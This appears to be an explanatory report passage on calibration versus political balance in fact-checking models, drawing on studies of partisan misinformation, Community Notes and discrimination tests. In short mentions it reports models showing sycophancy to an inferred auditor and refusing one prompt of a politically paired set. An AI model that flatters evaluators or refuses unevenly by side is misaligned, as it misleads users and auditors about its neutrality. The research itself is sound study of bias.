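If wrongly flagging a true claim is four times as bad as missing a false one, the threshold is 80%. The formula doesn't depend on which side made the claim, so the threshold is the same for both sides unless errors about one side do more harm.

This standard is compatible with calibration by side, but it usually produces unequal flag and error rates. The moderately skilled checker in the first section used a single threshold, but it flagged 20% of Side A's claims and 60% of Side B's, and its error rates also differed between the sides. A developer who promises one standard should therefore expect supporters of one side to find statistics that look unfair.

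A common threshold is also not enough to ensure fair treatment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of a bank that wants to refuse loans to a minority. The bank could estimate risk from each applicant's neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. Its estimates could still be calibrated, but it would reject reliable borrowers who live in high-risk areas. A fact-checker could similarly research each of Side A's claims but give every Side B claim a score of 40%. With a common threshold of 30%, it would flag everything Side B said, including 600 true claims. The same standard therefore has to apply to the search for evidence as well as the threshold.

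### The same claim from different speakers

Speaker-blindness resembles what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality, in which a system gives much the same answer when the information attached to a question changes. It can conflict with calibration, even though it sounds like the least controversial kind of fairness.

Suppose politicians from both sides often say that a council "cut the library budget by 12%", each talking about a different town. From the wording alone, a model estimates that such claims are false 30% of the time. The actual rate is 20% for speakers from Side A and 40% for speakers from Side B. If the model scores every claim 30%, its scores are ten percentage points too high for Side A and ten too low for Side B. If it also uses the speaker's party, it can give calibrated scores of 20% and 40%, but it then treats identically worded claims differently. At a threshold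 of 35%, it would flag the claim from Side B and pass the one from Side A. If the model's only inputs are the wording and the party, no single score can be right for both sides.

A claim's truth doesn't depend on the speaker's party, so if politicians from both sides make the claim about the same library, they are both right or both wrong. The speaker's party helps a model estimate whether the claim is true only when the model doesn't have the budget.

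Criminal courts have faced a version of this problem with gender. In the Broward County data, women with a COMPAS risk score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that ignoring gender therefore leads to unduly harsh decisions about women. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and in 2016 its Supreme Court approved the practice because it made the estimates more accurate.

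Political party is harder to defend as evidence, because a verdict on a claim affects the speaker's reputation. Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *On the Possibility of Testimonial Justice*, show that the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues also applies to judgements of how credible speakers are. They borrow the distinction between measurements and contests from the theory of testing. A test that helps a student choose a suitable course is a measurement, and using group statistics to improve it may be acceptable. A test that decides who gets a place at Harvard is a contest, and using group statistics there could be unfair to an applicant. By this reasoning, a newsroom might use party to decide which claims to check first, but not when it publishes verdicts. Some systems are hard to classify as one or the other. Stewart and Nielsen cite a 2018 *Washington Post* report that Facebook was rating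 its users' trustworthiness from zero to one.

Some philosophers would object to using a speaker's party to judge their claims, even if the judgments were perfectly calibrated. A common principle is that listeners should give speakers as much credibility as the evidence supports. Lackey (2018) argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* that this principle fails to rule out some injustices, since a speaker who gets the right amount of credibility still loses out if everybody else gets too much. Luzzi argues in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* that a listener can wrong a speaker even while giving them exactly the credibility they merit. A Side B politician who checks every figure could reasonably resent being presumed, at the start, to have a 40% chance of being wrong because of what colleagues say. The politician's own record would be better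 and less objectionable evidence.

Hiding the party label may be less effective than it seems because, as Hardt and colleagues warn, a model can often infer a group from other details. Political slogans and favourite subjects are easy clues. A model that sees only text will give identical sentences identical scores, but it may still score a claim lower because it is phrased in Side B's usual language. A developer can test for this by rewording the claim in neutral terms and checking whether the score changes. Adding the label doesn't always help either. In *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), two older models, Llama2-70b and GPT-3.5, detected misinformation most accurately when given only the statement.

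### When better evidence removes the dilemma

If the model can look up each town's library budget, it no longer needs to guess from the speaker's party whether a claim is false. It can assign a nearly 100% probability of being false to the false claims and a nearly 0% probability to the true ones, whoever makes them.

Weaker evidence can also remove the dilemma, as long as party doesn't help predict whether a claim is false once the evidence is known. Claims with the same evidence must then be equally likely to be false on both sides. Suppose the model can't find the budgets but can see whether a claim cites a document, and the numbers are as follows.

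| | False claims, Side A | False claims, Side B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a document | 80 of 800 | 40 of 400 | 10% |
| Cites no document | 120 of 200 | 360 of 600 | 60% |

The model can now ignore the speaker and still be calibrated for each side. Side B's claims are false more often because fewer of them cite a document, and the scores already reflect that difference. The counts are the same as for the moderately skilled checker, so the error rates are still very unequal. Better evidence can therefore make calibration compatible with ignoring the speaker well before it makes calibration compatible with equal error rates.

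A developer can check whether party still matters by comparing how often each side's claims are false at the same score. Suppose a model gives some claims from each side a 60% chance of being false. If 50% of Side A's and 65% of Side B's turned out to be false, the model's evidence would be missing something related to party. Such gaps are most likely for breaking news and private conversations, where there may be no records to look up.

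### Calibration within many groups

A model can be calibrated for each side overall and still make large errors within a side. Suppose it gives every Side B claim a 40% chance of being false. If half of the claims are about crime and 60% of those are false, while the other half are about taxes and 20% of those are false, the estimate is right for Side B as a whole but too low for crime and too high for taxes. A Side B speaker who makes accurate claims about taxes therefore gets a worse score than they deserve.

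Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration* for such cases. A model is multicalibrated if its scores are approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, so one claim might count as a Side B claim, a claim about taxes and a claim with no named source. Each group must be large enough to measure and identifiable from the model's data. Without those limits, the requirement would amount to perfect prediction.

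A simple method starts with any set of scores and looks for a group in which a score differs from the share of claims with that score that are false. It replaces the score with the observed share for that group and repeats until no large discrepancy remains. Each correction reduces the model's mean squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that developers can make any predictor multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy. Forcing error rates to match, however, can reduce accuracy.

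Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, estimated whether a language model's answers were correct and found a case where apparently good calibration hid large errors. For one set of answers about computer security, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

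Fedorova and colleagues then corrected the scores for features of the written reasoning as well as for topic. This reduced mean squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with correcting for topic alone. They also proved that extra groups can improve accuracy only if they add information about the model's errors.

Another of their results is more useful for the speaker problem. Correcting only for features of the reasoning also improved calibration across topics, although the method never used the topics. A political fact-checker might similarly correct its scores for claims with no named source or no date, and become better calibrated by side without using party, though this isn't guaranteed to work. If the developer includes each side as a group, the scores will be calibrated by side, but the model will need to know the speaker's side and may again score identical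 claims differently.

Multicalibration can also improve language models that grade other models' answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats the known biases of these graders as failures of calibration within groups. Correcting these failures reduced the biases and improved grading on five benchmarks.

### Equal help

Calibration doesn't directly limit how well a model can respond to each side's requests for speeches or summaries. A model can explain two tax plans with equal care and still point out that one plan's figures are wrong. Equal help conflicts with calibration only if it means presenting both sets of figures as equally reliable, or making both plans sound equally convincing whatever the evidence.

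One way to measure equal help is to ask people on each side whether they approve of the answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one with the highest approval among the possible answers that both sides approve of equally. Suppose 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one answer, 65% of each side approve of a second, and 30% of each side approve of a refusal. The second answer is the neutral one, because both sides approve of it equally and more than they approve of the refusal.

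Stray and colleagues tested this definition with 7,434 Americans and 20 controversial issues. On every issue, at least one AI answer won high approval from both sides. The most successful type of answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. On average, the two sides differed by less than 5% in their approval of these answers. Approval was also less than 10% below that of answers that took the participant's own side.

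They deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to have a carbon tax, and left out questions such as whether the climate is changing. This restriction matters because if many people on one side believe something false, they may disapprove of an accurate correction, and a vague answer could come closer to equal approval than an accurate one.

### Mirror images and false parallels

Evaluators often test for balance with pairs of claims that differ only in which side they favour. Good pairs are hard to find because claims with parallel wording can differ in truth. For "Crime rose under the Side A mayor" and "Crime rose under the Side B mayor", police figures might show a rise in one case and a fall in the other. A model that applied one standard of evidence would judge both claims by the same kind of figures and correctly reach opposite verdicts. A test that required matching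 verdicts would penalise it.

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem in studies of people. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, reviewed 51 experiments in which participants judged nearly identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. Liberals and conservatives both rated the information more favourably when it supported their side, and to a similar degree. Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, replied that judging new information in light of earlier beliefs can be rational, and that discussing bias makes no sense without a standard of accuracy. Ditto and colleagues answered in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that earlier beliefs should influence a person's conclusion, but that people who use them to judge the quality of new evidence may never learn from it.

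A model should give equally good evidence the same weight for both sides, even when it then reaches different conclusions about them. Suppose earlier evidence gives an 80% chance that crime rose under Side A's mayor and a 20% chance that it rose under Side B's. Two equally good surveys, one for each mayor, then report a rise. Each survey was three times as likely to report a rise if crime had risen as if it had not. The odds that crime rose therefore go from 4 to 12 for Side A's mayor, a probability of 92%, and from 0.25 to 0.75 for Side B's, a probability of 43%. An evaluator could fairly complain if the model praised the methods of one survey and criticised the same methods in the other.

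True but misleading claims raise a separate problem. "Burglaries in the village rose by 50%" might be true because there were two burglaries one year and three the next. Flagging this claim is a false alarm if the labels record only literal truth, but it is correct if labellers count misleading claims as false, which also raises the side's base rate of false claims. A model could also leave the claim unflagged and add the missing numbers. If it did this only for Side A's misleading claims, the unequal treatment wouldn't show up in its flag rates or error rates. One standard of evidence should therefore include a common rule for adding context. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) offers a possible starting point by defining cherry-picking as presenting only the facts that support a narrative and omitting contradictory information that is readily available.

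The same paper uses a language model to compare answers on paired topics and score uneven treatment as political bias. This works only if the topics are comparable. Suppose a court convicted a Side A minister of bribery, while prosecutors dropped a similar case against a Side B minister for lack of evidence. An accurate model would write more harshly about the Side A minister, and a grader that checked only for symmetry would score its answers as biased.

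*Poli-Bias* (2026) tries to make its pairs comparable by describing legally equivalent actions and swapping the countries involved. Across 5,600 prompt pairs, all seven models treated countries in tension or active conflict less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Some of the unevenness came from models refusing one prompt in a pair or rejecting its premise. Rejecting a premise could be a sign of bias, or it could be accurate because the real country hadn't done what the prompt described. Fictional countries avoid this problem because they have no history, although few users ask about them.

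Whole sets of questions can be lopsided too. The Political Compass Test, which researchers often use on language models, has 62 items. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counted 36 that lean right and 20 that lean left, so a model that tends to agree with everything will appear more right-wing than it is. A larger set of topics might be more representative, as Baron and Jost suggested for the psychological studies. But Ditto and colleagues doubted that anyone could define the full population of political opinions, let alone draw a sample that most researchers would accept.

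The table shows how each meaning of balance fares when base rates differ.

| Meaning of balance | Conflict with calibration by side? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | Yes for average scores; sometimes for flag rates | Equal average scores are never calibrated. Equal flag rates always cause errors, even for a judge who knows every answer. |
| Equal error rates | Yes for average scores; sometimes for flags | The conflict disappears with perfect prediction. Imperfect models can sometimes have equal error rates at a chosen threshold. |
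| One standard of evidence | No | Flag rates and error rates will usually differ. |
| Speaker-blindness | Sometimes | There is a conflict if party still helps to predict falsehood after the model has considered the other evidence. |
| Equal help | No | A conflict arises if the model has to present unequal evidence as equal. |

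## Whether one side makes more false claims, and who decides

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates matters only if the two sides' base rates differ. For real parties, there is good evidence of a difference in one setting, American social media between about 2016 and 2024. Conservative users shared more material that raters judged untrustworthy or misleading than liberal users did, even when many of the raters were conservatives. But a developer can't assume the same gap applies to a chatbot, because the researchers counted links, posts and beliefs, and a chatbot has to be calibrated on the claims its own users ask about.

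### Which claims to count

A side's base rate of false claims could describe the claims its politicians and supporters make, those they pass on, those fact-checkers choose to examine, those its supporters believe, or those people put to a chatbot. These sets of claims can have very different base rates because people choose what to repeat, check and ask about.

Suppose again that 200 of Side A's 1,000 claims and 400 of Side B's are false. Users ask a chatbot about a tenth of each side's true claims. They also ask about half of Side A's false claims, which tend to be outlandish, but only a fifth of Side B's, which sound plausible. The chatbot receives 180 claims from Side A, of which 100 are false, and 140 from Side B, of which 80 are false. Among the claims it receives, the base rate of falsehood is 56% for Side A and 57% for Side B. Although Side B makes twice as many false claims, the chatbot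 hardly faces a conflict between balance and calibration. If users were more suspicious of Side B's false claims instead, the gap between the chatbot's base rates could be as wide as the original gap between 20% and 40%, or wider.

### Links to untrustworthy sites

American conservatives had long accused social networks of suspending them more often than liberals. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024), published in *Nature*, describes a test of whether users' behaviour could explain the difference. The researchers drew a random sample of 9,000 from 100,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020. Half had used a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half had used one supporting Joe Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

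The researchers also examined which news sites these people had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake news sites. In case the fact-checkers were biased, the researchers also collected ratings from members of the public, balanced by party. By both sets of ratings, people who had used the Trump hashtag shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

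Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that the public panel had 970 Republicans and Democrats, and that the gap remained when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. The balanced panel gave relatively high ratings to the right-leaning *New York Post* and *Daily Mail* as well as to *The New York Times*, so it was not simply marking down conservative outlets. Its lowest ratings went to obscure sites such as Before It's News.

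However, sharing four times as many bad links doesn't establish a higher base rate, because someone who posts four times as much will share four times as many bad links even if the proportion is the same. The average rating of the sites is more informative because posting more doesn't change an average, and it was significantly lower for the Trump group. Even so, these ratings describe sites rather than claims, and both trusted and untrustworthy sites can publish true or false stories.

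The argument about enforcement is that unequal suspensions alone are not evidence of bias, because a politically neutral policy would also produce them. In an invented example, if every link to a low-quality site carried a 1% chance of suspension, whoever posted it, a network would suspend about 18% of people who posted 20 such links and 5% of people who posted five. But the researchers did not rule out bias by Twitter, and Reason points out that it is still unclear exactly why Twitter suspended these accounts.

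The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries. In one survey experiment across all 16 countries, conservatives shared a larger number of plainly false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. Prominent conservatives in Britain and Germany, including politicians, also linked to lower-quality news sites than their liberal counterparts did.

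None of this shows that conservatives are more dishonest or more gullible by nature. People who post about politics are unusual, and the researchers warn that the pattern may differ among average voters or in other periods. Conservatives may also have shared more misinformation because they encountered more of it. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, found that conservatives in Twitter discussions of COVID-19 were more likely both to see misinformation and to share it. The cause doesn't matter for calibration, because a base rate is only a frequency. But it does affect how long that frequency will last, since a change in what prominent conservatives or liberals say could alter it within an election cycle.

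### Community Notes and the bridging rule

Links make up a small part of what people post, and a site's reputation is a rough guide to any one claim. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, therefore studied judgements of individual posts and used no professional fact-checkers. Their data came from Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers, called contributors, write notes correcting posts they think are misleading. Other contributors rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, a kind of rule engineers call *bridging*.

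The rule works through an equation that predicts each rating. In Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues' *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the programme's original title, its designers at Twitter give it as

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The system has no data on raters' parties. It finds the leniency, helpfulness and viewpoint values that best fit the ratings, so raters who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint values. If a note's viewpoint matches the rater's, the last term is positive and accounts for some of the approval. The note's helpfulness is the approval left over after accounting for shared viewpoints and lenient raters, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

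A simplified example shows the effect. Let the overall average be 0.2, let every rater be equally lenient, and let raters in the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ninety raters from the first camp call a note helpful and ten from the second call it unhelpful. The equation fits these ratings exactly if the note has a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. X's threshold for publication is 0.4, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. A second note gets 80% approval from each camp. Its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.6, so X publishes it. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% approval from whoever happened to vote, would have published the first note and hidden the second. (The real system also pulls its estimates towards zero when a note has few ratings, and X applies further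 checks.)

The inferred viewpoints track American politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, recomputed them from 135 million ratings. They found that 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the viewpoint scale, and 94.6% of the notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

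Renault and colleagues studied 218,382 notes proposed in English between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed, and used a language model to settle doubtful cases.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
| Proposed notes that raters upheld | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
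| Number of notes upheld | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

X flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones, a figure that is the product of the two ratios above it. Contributors proposed about one and a half times as many notes on Republican posts, and those notes were about one and a half times as likely to win approval from both camps. A proposal alone is weak evidence against a post, since raters upheld only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts in this period.

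Posting more does not appear to explain why Republicans collected more notes. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans, although the Republican share had grown since Elon Musk bought the company. After the researchers adjusted for topic, number of followers, verified status and how much the person posted, notes on Republican posts still had about 63% higher odds of approval. The difference also remained when they assigned parties using only one of their two methods based on followed accounts, though the ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method.

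Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar difference using another method of placing accounts on the political scale. Among American posts with at least one proposed note, 12.9% of those by right-leaning users received a published note, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. They warn against reading too much into this, because they could examine only posts that still existed. Users had deleted 33.4% of the posts that received a published note, compared with 15.1% of the others. If left-leaning users delete corrected posts more readily, the remaining posts exaggerate the gap. The same problem could affect Renault and colleagues' figures to the extent that they couldn't identify who wrote the deleted posts.

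### What people on each side believe

A side's supporters can spread few false claims and still believe many, or the reverse. Psychologists have studied belief by showing people true and false headlines, with mixed results. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, argues that this is partly due to the choice of headlines. In one widely cited study of 24 headlines, Clinton supporters were better than Trump supporters at telling real news from fake. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed its data using 500 random selections of 16 of the headlines, each balanced between true and false and between the parties. Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2% of the selections. The original result was right on average for those 24 headlines, but a study using a slightly different set would have had about an even chance of missing it.

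To avoid this problem, Clemm von Hohenberg sampled news at random. Half of the 80 items came from 775,282 articles on Google News and half from 710 items that three fact-checking organisations had examined, all from October 2019 to May 2020. Each of 1,393 Americans rated the accuracy of eight items from 0 to 6. On average, extreme liberals rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, and extreme conservatives 0.60 points higher. But liberals were more inclined to believe an item because it suited their politics, while extreme conservatives showed no measurable tendency to do so. Clemm von Hohenberg describes both differences as modest.

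The false items in the sample leaned conservative, about half a point more so than the true ones on a scale from −2 to 2. When Clemm von Hohenberg discarded items until true and false news were politically balanced, both differences between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear. The two samples suit different purposes. The balanced sample comes closer to comparing people's ability under equal conditions, while the unbalanced one is meant to reflect the news in circulation. A developer estimating base rates would want an unbalanced sample, preferably drawn from real requests to the chatbot.

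Research on conspiracy theories gives the clearest examples of partisan gaps that vanish or reverse. Enders, Farhart and colleagues (2022), in *Are Republicans and Conservatives More Likely to Believe Conspiracy Theories?*, found no systematic difference between the sides. The gap's size and direction depended on which theories the researchers asked about and when. According to PsyPost's *Republicans and Democrats are equally susceptible to conspiracy theories, study finds* (2022), the association between conservatism and conspiratorial thinking in these data came largely from 2016, was tiny, and changed direction over the years.

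Which side believes a conspiracy theory often depends on its subject. *On modeling the correlates of conspiracy thinking* lists theories about Barack Obama's birth certificate and voter fraud among the beliefs associated with party or ideology, but reports that neither predicted a general tendency to see conspiracies after accounting for other traits. Research described in *Conspiracy Theories* found that liberals were more inclined to believe that President Bush ordered the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some evidence does point to a general difference. In the two studies in *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not*, more conservative participants scored higher on a measure of conspiratorial thinking, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.31.

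These findings concern belief, so they don't contradict the results on sharing. Even if both sides were equally inclined to believe conspiracy theories, one could still post many more of them. But the findings are a reason not to treat a base rate as a fixed property of a party. A chatbot that learned from 2020 that claims about stolen elections usually come from the right could be badly calibrated after an election whose result the left refuses to accept.

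### How fact-checkers choose claims

Fact-checkers' archives are a convenient source of labelled claims but far from a random sample of political speech. In Clemm von Hohenberg's sample, 31 of the 40 fact-checked items were false, compared with none of the 40 from Google News. (Even if 7% of the articles on Google News were false, a random sample of 40 would contain no false ones about one time in twenty.) All the false news in the study therefore came from the fact-checkers' archives, and so did the evidence that false news leaned conservative. Clemm von Hohenberg calls fact-checkers' choice of claims "somewhat of a black box" and thinks some bias in deciding what deserves checking is probably unavoidable.

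Such bias can make the side that fact-checkers trust less look more honest. Suppose each side makes 1,000 claims, of which 20% are false. Fact-checkers examine half of each side's false claims. They also examine 40 of Side A's 800 true claims and 80 of Side B's, because they trust Side B less and check its routine statements more often. In their archive, 100 of Side A's 140 claims are false (71%), compared with 100 of Side B's 180 (56%). Counts can mislead in the other direction. If the fact-checkers instead chose claims from both sides in the same way but examined twice as many from Side B, the archive would contain twice as many false claims from Side B, even though the percentage would be the same for both sides.

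An archive can still be useful for training a model to recognise false claims, but it is a poor source for estimating how common they are. A model that learned its base rates from an archive in which three-quarters of the claims were false would greatly overestimate how often ordinary political statements are false.

Researchers also define misinformation differently. Some count links to low-quality sites, while others count posts that have drawn a helpful correction, claims that fact-checkers have rated false, or belief in a conspiracy. Reason calls the category "vague, subjective, and highly contested", and the definition can determine whether one side appears to make more false claims. Suppose Side A and Side B each make 1,000 claims. Side A's include 100 fabrications and 300 misleading uses of real statistics, while Side B's include 200 of each. Counting only fabrications gives base rates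 of 10% for Side A and 20% for Side B. Counting anything seriously misleading gives 40% for both. Neither definition is unreasonable, but a model calibrated under one will be miscalibrated under the other, and both sides have an interest in which one a developer adopts.

### What biased labels can do

So far, this report has assumed that whoever labels a claim gets it right, or at least makes mistakes evenly across both sides. But about 70% of Republicans think fact-checkers favour one side, according to a survey that Wojcik and colleagues cite. If they are right, the measured gap between the parties could be an artefact of biased labels, and a model well calibrated to those labels would reproduce it.

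If two sides each make 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, labelling errors can still make one look less accurate. Suppose a labeller judges all of Side A's claims correctly and catches all of Side B's false claims, but also marks 10% of Side B's 800 true claims as false. Those 80 mistakes raise Side B's measured rate of false claims from 20% to 28%. A model trained on these labels wrongly learns that Side B makes 40% more false claims than Side A.

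A test against the same labels can't reveal the error. If the model reproduces every label, it will score as perfectly calibrated, with no false alarms or misses on either side. But the model flags 10% of Side B's true claims and none of Side A's, and only 200 of its 280 flags on Side B are right. If a critic complained that the model flagged Side B more often, the developer would reply that the base rates differ and show the critic the labels. Yet the critic's crude remedy, equal flag rates, would be accurate here. The previous section's objection to equal flag rates holds only if the base rates truly differ.

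Bias of this kind has the most effect when false claims are rare. The table assumes that both sides make false claims at the same rate. It gives the share of Side B's true claims that a labeller would have to mark as false to make Side B's base rate look 2.3 times as high as Side A's, if the labeller made no other mistakes.

| Actual base rate on both sides | True claims from Side B wrongly marked false |
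|---|---|
| 20% | 32.5% |
| 5% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 1.3% |

If most claims are true, a large ratio between the parties' rates of false claims isn't strong evidence by itself, because mislabelling a small share of one side's true claims could produce it. A labeller who got a third of those true claims wrong would be obviously bad, but one who got 1.3% wrong might pass for excellent, since any spot check would find almost every label correct.

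Biased labels can hide a real difference too. If 300 of Side B's claims were false and the labeller marked a third of them as true, Side B's measured rate would be 20%, the same as Side A's. Developers who choose lenient labels for one party to avoid accusations of bias would get this result, and their tests would again show nothing wrong.

The evidence limits how much of the American gap labellers' politics can explain. In the study of Twitter links, the professional ratings and the balanced panel's ratings produced about the same fourfold difference, so a bias found only among professionals can't explain it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also cite several studies in which ratings by politically balanced groups of ordinary people agreed closely with fact-checkers' ratings. These results give some reassurance about claims ordinary people can judge, but less about technical claims, where the panel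 may know little, or claims on which the panel's two halves disagree and their average falls in the middle.

### The outcome test

Someone who suspects a double standard in flagging can check how often the flags on each side's claims turn out to be wrong. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach, now called the *outcome test*, for detecting discrimination in lending. If a bank requires more of minority applicants than of white ones, the minority borrowers it accepts should repay more often. Similarly, a fact-checker who flags Side B's claims on weaker grounds should be wrong about Side B more often than about Side A. Comparing flag rates instead is called a *benchmark test*. The outcome test avoids its main problem, which is that unequal flag rates may only reflect unequal base rates of false claims.

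*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) uses police searches to explain a well-known flaw in the outcome test. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers know each driver's chance and search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They apply the same rule to everyone, yet searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers succeed 50% of the time. An outcome test would wrongly suggest that officers used a lower threshold for searching black drivers.

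A double standard shows up in the treatment of borderline cases, the people or claims just above and below the threshold. A success rate is an average over all cases above the threshold, so it also depends on how many obvious cases each group has. This problem, called *infra-marginality*, is also why calibrated scores with a common threshold can produce unequal precision.

The problem can even reverse the conclusion. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of one group of drivers and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both tests point to discrimination against the first group. That is correct if officers search drivers in the first group when the chance of contraband is at least 30%, and drivers in the second when it is at least 35%. But the same figures could equally arise if the threshold for the second group is only 25%, which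 would be discrimination against the second group, and guilty drivers are easier to tell from innocent ones in that group.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, found a condition that excludes such reversals. The condition is that when people are sorted by their chance of, say, carrying contraband, one group makes up a steadily larger share at each higher level. At least one of the two tests must then point in the right direction. So if the tests agree, their conclusion is sound, but if they disagree, the two rates don't show which test is misleading. The condition tends to hold when members of both groups are about equally hard to judge. They found that it held approximately in data on lending, law school, COMPAS scores and police stops.

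Contributors who propose Community Notes flag Republican posts more often, although Democrats post more, so the benchmark test suggests that they are harder on Republicans. But raters uphold 10.41% of the notes on Republican posts and 6.78% of those on Democratic ones, so the outcome test suggests that contributors flag Democrats on weaker grounds. Because the two tests point in opposite directions, Gaebler and Goel's result doesn't establish a double standard against either party.

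A lower bar for flagging Republicans can't explain both figures by itself. If posts by Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to be misleading, with the same mix of obvious and borderline cases, a lower bar would lead contributors to flag more Republican posts. But the additional flags would be weak, so raters would uphold a smaller share of the flags on Republican posts than on Democratic ones. In the data, they upheld a larger share. The sides must also differ in some other way, either in the posts or in how contributors write and judge the notes. The simplest candidate is that more of the Republican posts were misleading.

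Other explanations remain possible because contributors mostly challenge their opponents, so different people write the notes on each party's posts. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found that 71.2% of notes fell on their author's own side of the political scale. If critics of Republicans wrote clearer notes with better sources, raters would uphold more of them even if both parties' posts were equally bad. Some evidence suggests that left-leaning writers don't have a general advantage. Among notes that cited professional fact-checks, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that raters upheld 26.9% of those by right-leaning contributors and 17.6% of those by left-leaning ones. But such notes are a small and unusual group.

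Loan repayment is also a matter of record, while whether a note is "helpful" is another judgement, made by another group of people. If that judgement favours one party, the outcome test will too, and no statistical condition can fix this.

### What agreement between opponents can show

Bridging is a good defence against one kind of biased judgement, because a majority from one party can't publish a note by outvoting the other. Renault and colleagues use this to answer the objection that Community Notes might have too many Democratic contributors. Such an imbalance would inflate the number of notes proposed on Republican posts, but the requirement for agreement should remove many of the unfair ones. The share of notes that are on Republican posts should therefore fall between proposal and publication. Instead, it rose from 60% to 70%.

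The balanced panels that rated news sites give similar protection, and the ratings by Republicans alone give more, because hostility from Democrats can't explain why Republican raters consider a site untrustworthy. But researchers selected the 60 sites and contributors selected the posts, so neither set of raters chose everything it judged.

Bridging also leaves most disputes unresolved. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X published about 12% of the notes that called a post misleading, while raters agreed to reject 3% and reached no decision on the other 85%. The share published varied by topic. In the weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, X published 6.9% of notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all notes. Election notes in Britain, France and Germany also had lower publication rates than notes overall, but X published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation.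 The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found in *The trust consensus paradox* that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished.

If the two sides post different kinds of falsehood, this selection can create a gap between them. Imagine that each side makes 100 misleading posts and that each post gets one accurate note. Side A's posts include 80 on divisive political questions and 20 plain hoaxes, while Side B has 50 of each. If X publishes 7% of the notes on divisive posts and 39% of those on hoaxes, about 13 of Side A's posts and 23 of Side B's will carry a public note. Side B will appear to have made nearly twice as many misleading posts, although both sides made the same number. Renault and colleagues adjusted for topic, which should remove part of any such effect, but broad topics like politics and health include both divisive questions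 and plain hoaxes.

The gap varied by subject. Republicans wrote 81.9% of the flagged posts about health, 73.3% of those about politics and 63.7% of those about the economy. So a chatbot that mostly gets questions about economic figures might have a smaller difference in base rates than one that gets questions about vaccines.

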